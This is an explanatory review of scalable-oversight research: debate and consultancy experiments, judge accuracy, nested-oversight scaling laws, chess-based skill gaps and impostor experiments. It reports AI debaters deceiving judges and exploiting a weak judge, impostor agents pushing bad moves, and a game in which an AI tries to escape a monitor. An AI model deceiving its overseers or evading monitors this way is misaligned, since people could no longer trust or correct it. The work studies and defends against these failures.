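Training a system to win debates is dangerous if it mainly learns to deceive. Khan and colleagues tested this by running a tournament among 20 AI debaters of different strengths. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. More persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the right answer. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate with more persuasive models. Human judges were also less accurate in debates between weaker models.

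In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate. Julian Michael, who worked on the student experiment, pointed out a problem with this result in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). The AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. Since its overall accuracy was 54%, it must have accepted roughly 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones. Honest consultants had almost no room to become more convincing, so greater persuasiveness could help mainly the dishonest ones.

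*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), led by Samuel Arnesen, was a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge. The researchers trained a Llama model by having it debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not see. The judge again became more accurate as the debaters improved, by about 4% according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In a one-turn version, more skilful consultants also made the judge more accurate, so there is better evidence that persuasive debaters help judges than that persuasive consultants harm their accuracy.

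Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence about what would happen if both sides argued as well as possible. Their models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and some conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. A model more willing to defend wrong answers might gain more from practice at lying.

### Debate without verified quotes

A verified quotation gives the judge a fact that neither debater can fake. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where such evidence exists. Without it, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not detect this. The researchers expect useful debates to rely on other checkable evidence, such as trusted publications, experimental data or simulations.

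The bank could check quotations from its payment software just as easily, but an exact match would show only that a line of code exists. The dispute might be about what that line does when two transfers arrive together. Michael and colleagues propose letting debaters run programs for questions like this. They are less sure about knowledge that comes from thousands of examples, such as an expert's intuition, because there may be no short extract that justifies it.

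Quotations may also explain why Michael and colleagues saw little sign of the obfuscated arguments that had made the physics debates fail. An honest debater who can't find the faulty step in an argument may still be able to quote a sentence that contradicts its conclusion, but the physics debaters had no text to quote. The two experiments also used different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of quotations.

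The questions also have known answers, which researchers need to score the judges. Khan and colleagues relied less on those answers elsewhere, using only a model's preferences to make debaters more persuasive and selecting human judges by how well they explained their decisions and agreed with one another. But they still chose questions on which every careful reader had agreed. Outside the laboratory, both answers may be wrong, or the right one may depend on why the user is asking. Michael and colleagues accept that debaters would then need to learn about the user's situation, which would give them a new opportunity to manipulate the judge.

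They also hope that a judge who finds a debate confusing will report low confidence instead of choosing the wrong side. Their own judges managed this only partly. In human debates, judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were more cautious. Discarding their judgements below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

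Using stories limits the experiment. Bowman notes that if a debate continues long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story and the judge can ignore their arguments. Hiding the text also does not reduce the judge's ability to reason. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, agreed with a critic that debate needed testing in other domains and said that early attempts on other tasks had not worked. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge.

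Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, again used stories hidden from the judge, with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They started with 35 debating instructions in seven styles, including logic, flattery and deception. Over 20 generations, they repeatedly discarded the less successful half and had a model write variations on the rest. In one test with the smallest model, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate judgements, with a correlation of 0.89. That test used only ten questions and included instructions the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, deception overtook logic as the most successful style in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not train for persuasion alone.

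These models are weak by the standards of 2026, but if a stronger judge has memorized the stories, hiding the text no longer creates an information gap. The stories are freely available online, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. Khan and colleagues' AI judge scored only 48% without help, so it had apparently memorized little of use.

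## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks the skill

Debate helps much less when the judge can already see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in 2024 by comparing tasks where the judge had less information than the debaters with tasks where the judge had less skill. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and reduced every question to two possible answers. In three collections, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as arithmetic, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The ninth combined text with images, which everyone could see.

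Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants. The judges were AI models too: Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker ones. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy on all three types of task. Whether it was better than no help at all depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
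|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions, and debate made no clear difference on them. When an article was hidden from the judges, each would have done better by reading it than by following a debate about it.

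A debate about a hidden article gives the judge facts it can't get any other way. When nothing is hidden, the judge already has an opinion, and a debate can change a right answer to a wrong one as easily as it corrects a wrong one. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly unaided. If debates lead it to abandon one right answer in ten, it loses eight, so it has to correct eight of its 20 wrong answers to be as accurate as it was without debate. The persuasiveness of the debaters also had less effect on accuracy when nothing was hidden, which Kenton and colleagues think is because the judge depends less on what debaters tell it.

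The judges' training may also matter. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so the judges may have had little practice judging debates. Giving them worked examples made no clear difference, and neither did longer debates.

### When the AI chooses which side to defend

The consultants in this comparison had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline. Kenton and colleagues therefore also compared *open consultancy*, in which the consultant defends the answer it believes, with *open debate*, in which one debater chooses which answer to defend and the other must argue against it.

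On the skill-gap tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right answer 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. As a result, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both settings, while the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

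Average accuracy can hide an improvement that matters for training. If 84 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves all 100 gives 84 correct verdicts. A second judge who rejects eight of the 16 wrong answers and eight of the right ones also gives 84 correct verdicts, but training on those verdicts would reward half as many wrong answers.

A measure called *macro-F1* shows the difference. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", it takes twice the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly and divides it by the sum of the times the judge gave the verdict and the times the judge should have given it. The score is the average of the two results. The judge who approves everything scores 46%, and the second judge scores 70%.

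In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this measure to test whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels for a stronger model's work. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote and defended a solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, so neither had to argue for something it thought false. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

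The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers could tell which solutions were right by checking whether each program passed a set of tests and whether each grid exactly matched the correct one.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate in macro-F1 (points) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own check (without critic → with critic) |
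|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | grids | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | grids | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. In the first three rows, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit.

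Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In both failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion without testing it. Since both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

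The gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. In the first pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with simpler instructions for the judge, to 3.3 with the 122-billion-parameter model as judge, and to 1.9 with both changes, which could be chance. Scores in debate stayed between 83% and 85% throughout, while scores without a critic rose from 69% to 82%. The critic added less because the better judge had fewer weaknesses for it to make up for.

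These experiments tested the labels but did not train a model on them. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 that did train with debate. In one, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

### Checking one step of a problem the judge cannot solve

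A critic can find a case that is easy to check, which helps a judge who couldn't have solved the problem. Suppose a program has to find the largest total of neighbouring numbers in a list, using at least one number. The judge can't devise a fast method or tell whether the proposed one is sound. The critic says the program fails on the list −3, −1, −2. The judge can follow the program through these three numbers and see that it starts with a best total of 0, replaces that only when it finds something larger, and so answers 0. The right answer is −1. The judge needs only simple arithmetic to confirm the fault, though finding the list may have taken considerable skill. On the grid puzzles, the critic could likewise point to an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong.

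Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what a person can achieve without a critic. In their example, an organiser must confirm that a conference schedule has no clashes. As with the bank's 100 subclaims, finding a single flaw at random can take many checks. Because people make mistakes, each check is also another chance to reject a good schedule. If the organiser misreads one sound requirement in 100, 50 checks will reject a perfect schedule about 40% of the time. A critic who names the clash reduces the work to a single check.

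Debate works only if the judge can use what the honest debater says. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Each puzzle gave the judge a list of simple facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat". The wrong answer was a chain of reasoning that swapped "is" and "is not". In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, although the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the wrong answer.

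Encouraging the judge to check more doesn't reliably help. In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges did no better, and often did worse, when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Elasky and colleagues told some judges to be sceptical and build their own test cases. On a sample of programs that the proposer and critic both considered correct, the judge invented a failing case, often through an arithmetic error, and overruled them both. Checking a disputed step is useful when the judge can do it accurately, but a weak judge may not be able to.

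Elasky and colleagues tried a few debates about mathematics and saw critics miss errors that no easy case would expose. In a problem about sharing sweets among 25 students, the proposer misread the question and answered 300. The critic called the derivation "logically sound", so the judge had no objection to examine. In another problem, the final answer was right but depended on an unproved claim that one sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted that claim too. Examples can't prove a claim about all sequences, though one counterexample can refute it, so a judge who can't follow proofs must take the critic's word whenever the critic finds nothing wrong.

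### People and AI models as judges

Most of these experiments used weak AI judges as a cheap substitute for people. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on debates by the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could use at most 100 words per round. Every judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

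| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. After the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, who defended the false statement half the time. Of these, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

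With so few people, the difference in final accuracy between the two groups (57.6% and 48.8%) could be due to chance. The changes of mind are better evidence. After a debate, about a third of the people who had been wrong switched answers, compared with a tenth of those who had been right. After a consultancy, people who had been wrong switched about as often as people who had been right.

The human and AI judges in the table started with very different knowledge, which makes it hard to conclude that debate helps people but not most AI models. The people knew little about the topics and were close to guessing, so they lacked information more than skill. The AI models had probably seen the facts in training, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

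For example, one debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had merely funded research and given up. One debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Readers who have heard of Concorde can settle the matter at once, but others must decide which debater sounds more believable, because no software verified the debaters' facts. The rules also required the dishonest debater to maintain that supersonic aircraft had never worked, which probably made the lie easier to expose.

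To remove the AI judges' head start, Carro and colleagues instructed half of them to hold a false view of the topic, which brought average accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. The Sonnet judges instructed to hold the false view became less accurate, falling from 13% to 8%. However, a model instructed to believe something may keep defending it because of the instruction, so it is a poor imitation of a person who is honestly mistaken.

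Other evidence suggests that weak models are unreliable substitutes for people. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, people judged the debates more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo did, though neither knew the answers. A non-expert often lacks facts but can follow a short argument about them, whereas a small model may know the facts and still fail at a simple reasoning puzzle.

Adding judges also worked differently for people than for models. Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people in groups of three, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from voting; half of these panels started with a majority that was wrong. When the copies had to discuss the question and reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they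 did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of five models did improve through discussion, from 58% to 64%. These judges were also given different personal backgrounds in their instructions, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models alone.

Experiments with a weak AI judge are therefore a reasonable test of a system in which AI judges will award the training rewards, but they are much weaker evidence about how well people would judge. People could do better or worse than a small model. A person may follow a simple objection that the model misses, but a person also gets tired and can't check thousands of programs. The experiments with the clearest skill gaps, by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, provide the least evidence about people because they used no human judges.

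### Debate compared with what?

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict the favourable results for debate. The researchers collected 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models gave different answers and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In *disagreement resolution*, both tried to find the truth. At each turn they identified the main point in dispute, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B then judged the result.

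| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts advising independently | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better expert of each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

The large gain from debate over no help is misleading, because debate also made the choice easier. Without help, the judge had to choose from all the exam options, on questions hard enough to divide two stronger models. The debates narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right. Tossing a coin between those two would have scored 50%, so on average the debaters' arguments gave these judges no useful guidance.

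Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The experts reached agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer on 605 of those. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how often the experts persuade each other of the right answer. In a sample where each expert was right half the time, disagreement resolution averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, so the experts learned from each other. But they could also persuade each other of a wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 together reached the right answer only about 38% of the time, although Claude alone was right on 64%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. If both experts wanted to mislead the judge, its habit of accepting nearly every agreement would leave almost no protection.

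Much of the conflict between the studies comes from their different baselines. In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate beat consultants who had to lie half the time, but it lost that lead in average accuracy when the consultants could choose their side. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a much harder baseline, two experts who each gave their honest opinion. Debate did beat an honest consultant in Elasky and colleagues' study, but their critic was free to agree with the proposer, whereas a debater who has to defend a wrong position gives the judge another misleading argument to see through.

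The tasks probably matter too. A judge can test an objection to a program or a grid by working through an example, but an objection to an answer in graduate-level chemistry may rely on knowledge the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues also use macro-F1, which gives more weight to catching wrong answers than plain accuracy does. Catching wrong answers is the main thing a critic does, so this measure favours debate more than accuracy would.

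The judge's ability accounts for some of the remaining differences. Gemma-3-4B was the judge in two of the studies, with different debaters and questions. It was right after 47.5% of Carro and colleagues' debates and an average of 47% of Jiang and colleagues', which is close to guessing between two answers. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with stronger judges, debate was about three percentage points better than disagreement resolution. A judge apparently needs some minimum skill before opposing arguments help, and a judge as good as the debaters gains little from them. People with little knowledge of a topic still benefited in Carro and colleagues' study, so the benefit may depend on how well the judge can follow an argument, not on how much the judge already knows. No study has varied these separately.

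### Problems with an answer key

The answer key in such experiments can be wrong. In earlier experiments, Elasky and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. After debates, judges approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposer's program, so debate seemed to be making them more gullible.

The researchers traced the problem to faulty instructions and tests. One task was to list the dates in a range, including both the first day and the last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs produced ten dates and the judge approved them, but the test required nine. An automated review flagged at least one problem in 646 of the collection's tasks, or 57%.

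The researchers could correct the answer key because anyone who reads that task can count the days. Like sandwiching, these studies use only tasks that human experts can judge, so they test oversight by a judge who lacks a skill some people have, not oversight of reasoning beyond all human understanding. If an AI system had a qualitative advantage and its judge disagreed with the best human answer, nobody could find out whether the judge or the answer was wrong by rereading the task.

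## Games: how oversight declines with the skill gap, and how far time makes up for it

The debate experiments used too few judges and debaters to show how quickly oversight gets worse as an AI system pulls ahead. Games are better suited to this because players have ratings. The Elo system, which Khan and colleagues used to rank their debaters, predicts a result from the difference between two ratings. If an overseer has rating G and its adversary has rating H, the overseer's expected score is

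1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. For an overseer 400 points behind, this is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. For one 800 points behind, it is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests up to 14 language models as both overseer and adversary in four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a saboteur. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversaries. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program in which the adversary may have hidden a fault. Wargames is a story in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and another model decides what happens.

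The researchers gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as adversary in each game, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played perfectly.

They checked this with a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win. The models' ratings roughly followed the expected pattern, and greater general ability stopped helping once a model had found the perfect strategy.

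The slope of the rising part determines how much a general advantage matters in a particular game. Suppose an overseer is 400 points behind its adversary in general ability, in a game where equal general ability gives even odds. The overseer wins 24% of the time if each general point is worth half a point in the game, and 1% of the time if each is worth two.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but no better adversaries. In Mafia, both sides improved with capability, but overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, adversaries improved faster than overseers. More capable adversaries were more likely to produce a working fault in the code, but no better at hiding one from the overseer.

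### Nested oversight

An overseer much less capable than an AI system might do better with intermediaries. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Recursive reward modelling uses the same idea. Engels and colleagues treat each step as a separate game. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the overseers' probabilities of winning each game to get the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

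Suppose the final system is 800 general points above the first overseer, and each general point is worth one point in the game for both sides. The table compares two games. When both players have equal general ability, one game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage and the other gives it none.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Success at each step, with advantage | Success of whole chain, with advantage | Success of whole chain, no advantage |
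|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps are best, but the chain still fails two times in three. Eight steps are worse because there are more chances to fail. Without the advantage, every extra step reduces the chance of success. Nesting therefore doesn't help in a game that favours the adversary, and even in a game that favours the overseer, the advantage has to be large for the chain to usually succeed. An 800-point advantage would raise the best chance of success to 88%.

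Engels and colleagues use the slopes they measured and the best number of steps for each game to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 general points stronger than the overseer. The chance is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge could score 50% in that game by tossing a coin.

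These are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. Multiplying the chances also assumes the steps are independent, but a model that evaded its overseer at step two would become the overseer at step three, where it might help the next model do the same.

Even a fairly reliable chain would be risky to use repeatedly. If overseeing each new generation of AI had a 90% chance of success and any failure was permanent, the chance of avoiding failure would fall below half by the seventh generation.

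### What a rating hides

Two overseers can be rated 400 points below the same adversary for different reasons. One may have equally good judgement but only a tenth of the time, while the other may have unlimited time and still misjudge what it sees. More time would help the first much more than the second, even though their ratings are the same.

A rating also assumes that if player A usually beats player B, and B usually beats player C, then A will usually beat C. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this fails. An overseer might similarly catch a strong adversary's usual tricks but fall for an unusual one from a weaker adversary.

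In board games, researchers can separate time from judgement by giving the same program longer to think. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller matched the chess program Komodo 9.3 against a copy of itself with twice as much time, playing 3,000 games at each of eight time limits. Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results, starting from a player with ten seconds per game plus a small allowance for each move.

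| Time doubled to (seconds) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 144 | 133 | 112 | 101 | 93 | 73 | 59 | 51 |
| Total gained | 144 | 277 | 389 | 490 | 583 | 656 | 715 | 766 |
| Games drawn | 49% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 70% | 73% | 77% |

The ten-second player could almost make up a 400-point deficit with eight times as much time. A player with 160 seconds gained only 276 points from sixteen times as much. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, a user called Ajedrecista fitted a curve to these results that levels off about 863 points above the ten-second player. If the curve is right, the 160-second player could gain at most about 373 points from more time.

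Some of this levelling off is due to the rules of chess. Strong players draw more often, and draws shrink the difference between their ratings. The copy with more time won 89% of the games that weren't drawn at the shortest limits, and still won 81% of them at the longest.

The value of a doubling therefore depends on the conditions. Uri Blass wrote in another thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), that it used to add about 70 points but now adds almost nothing for the best programs. According to *Useful data*, a page on the wiki of the chess program Stockfish, a 1% speed-up adds 2.10 points at a short time limit and 1.43 at a longer one. If every further 1% added as much, a doubling would add roughly 150 points at the short limit and 100 at the longer one. Kai Laskos, who had earlier estimated a ceiling for chess ratings, later rejected such general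 figures because they vary with the opponents and the opening positions.

Stockfish games also show how adding workers compares with speeding one up. Running on eight processor threads, Stockfish beats a single-threaded copy by 327 points, but it loses by 66 to a single-threaded copy given eight times as much time. Eight threads therefore achieve most, but not all, of what one thread eight times as fast would. This fits Grace's argument that a group is worth less than one individual who works as fast as the whole group combined. A group of human reviewers would probably fall further short of one faster reviewer, because people can't share their findings almost instantly, as processor threads can.

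### The exchange rate between search and training

Jones measured how much thinking time it takes to make up for weaker judgement in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The network judges a position without looking ahead, and a search program uses those judgements to explore possible future moves. More training improves the network's judgement, while more search is like giving it longer to think.

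On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. It also raised a player's rating by about 500 points, until the player approached perfect play. At those rates, a player 400 points behind because of weaker training would need about nine times as much search to catch up. A player 800 points behind would need about 76 times as much, and one 1,200 points behind about 670 times, which is beyond the largest search Jones tested (512 positions per move). The gains from search also levelled off for each network, so a poorly trained one might never catch up.

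Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computing power and the highest number won. In that lottery, a 400-point Elo lead means drawing exactly ten times as many numbers, and any player who is behind can catch up by drawing more.

If Hex works like the lottery, the stronger player has no insight that its opponent couldn't find with more attempts. Ratings rose smoothly as networks improved, though Jones had wondered whether they would jump when a network discovered some key idea. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relation between training and rating in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones cautions that the smoothness may be peculiar to simple games like Hex. A smooth curve could also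 result from many small insights, each raising the rating slightly.

Time spent searching can also improve judgement. AlphaZero trains its network on games it plays with the help of search, so the network learns to find good moves without search that it previously needed search to find. This improvement also has limits. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess program reached similar plateaus with 64 and 400 searches per move. It remained about 400 points below the top of the scale its developers set using Stockfish 13. They concluded that closing the gap would probably require changes to training, such as a larger network or more search during practice games.

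These exchange rates depend on exact rules and a clear win or loss, which many oversight tasks lack. A Hex program can test any idea by playing the game out to the end. An engineer who spends nine times as long on the bank's third system can run it on more cases, but has no equivalent way to establish that its central idea is sound.

### Deception Chess

An overseer who depends on advice also has to decide which advisers to trust. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) tested this with people. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent, with help from three advisers who were better than both. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make the player lose, but the player didn't know which was honest. The set-up imitates people who need help from AI systems on a problem they can't solve themselves, when some of those systems may be deceiving them.

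| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Advised player | Alex, rated about 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Computer opponent | about 1200–1300 | officially 1400, probably lower |
| Advisers | about 1500–1600 | about 1900 |
| Time used, out of three hours | about 2.5 hours | just over 2 hours |
| Result | won | lost |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% sure that a liar was honest | identified both liars |

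The ratings in the first game are rough equivalents on the US Chess Federation's scale, while those in the second come from Chess.com, where ratings run higher. Alex was about 400 points below the computer, so without help he could expect to score about 9%. He later said he had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers. He often recognised a suggested move as good even though he would not have thought of it himself. Recursive reward modelling relies on this gap between judging and producing.

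Alex was also lucky. One of the liars, aphyer, planned to give good advice until he had won Alex's trust, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could do much harm. The honest adviser once recommended a queen move that would have been a serious mistake, and aphyer talked Alex out of it by warning of a danger that he thought he had invented but was in fact real.

In the second game, the advisers couldn't explain much more than a move or two ahead to a beginner, so they argued about general principles. The honest adviser had more trouble justifying his suggestions than the liars had justifying theirs. With time running out, one liar urged Max to take a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once and lost his queen. Afterwards, Max was sure that this liar had been deceiving him. When he learned that there had been a second liar,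 he named the right person with 90% confidence.

Max was less skilled than Alex, had stronger advisers, struggled with chess notation and was short of time, so we can't tell from the game which of these kept him from winning. Readers of the report disagreed about whether the time pressure had spoiled the experiment or made it more realistic. *Deception Chess* included only these two games, and neither player played a comparison game without the lying advisers, so the games illustrate how deception can work but not how often it succeeds.

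### When longer thinking makes play worse

In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against a version of Stockfish rated 2200. On each turn they discussed four candidate moves of varying quality and voted on which to play. In some settings, one copy was an impostor that argued for a bad move. The researchers scored each game by how far ahead the models were at the end, in hundredths of a pawn, and took the median of 20 games.

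| Setting | No impostor | Strongest impostor |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | +198 | −284.5 |
| Warned that there might be an impostor | +46.5 | +145 |
| Separate detector removes suspects | not tested | +262 |

A single copy playing alone finished level. Warned copies wrote 57% more reasoning, but when there was no impostor they played worse than unwarned copies. Honest copies accused one another, and some suspected themselves. A chess program uses extra time to examine more moves, whereas these models used much of theirs on suspicion. Longer deliberation also didn't help in the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. Extra thinking time thus doesn't seem to improve language models' judgement by any fixed amount, because its value depends on what they use it for.

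Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that a group should not police itself, but in their results the warning had a large benefit when an impostor was present. With the medians treated as averages, the warning would be worthwhile if more than about a quarter of games contained an impostor as strong as this one.

The separate detector, a small language model, did better still. It read the discussion and removed any copy it rated more likely than not to be the impostor. It had not been trained on this impostor's strategies, and it only had to recognise deceptive arguments, not find good chess moves. But it had learned to do so from thousands of examples in which the researchers knew which copy was lying.

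## Reasoning that experts cannot follow: chess concepts and unreadable chains of thought

Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for decades, so chess is a rare chance to study a qualitative advantage directly. One such program, AlphaZero, was trained without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

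### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can pick up and use on a new problem. They assume each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, given by a vector *v*. Multiplying *v* by a position's activations *z* gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

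To find such vectors, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered and rejected. They looked for the simplest vector that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

"Simplest" means having the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries of *v* at zero. For example, if AlphaZero turns down a free pawn to gain room for its pieces, a vector that tracks room would fit. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They first tested the method on human-labelled strategic themes, and it ordered 92% of the held-out comparisons correctly.

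The search for new concepts used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. Most of the resulting vectors were still useless for teaching because they represented well-known ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The *teachability* filter used an earlier version of the network as a student. The student initially agreed with AlphaZero's choice of move less than 20% of the time. It trained on positions that illustrated the concept, and the researchers checked whether it then did better on new examples than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

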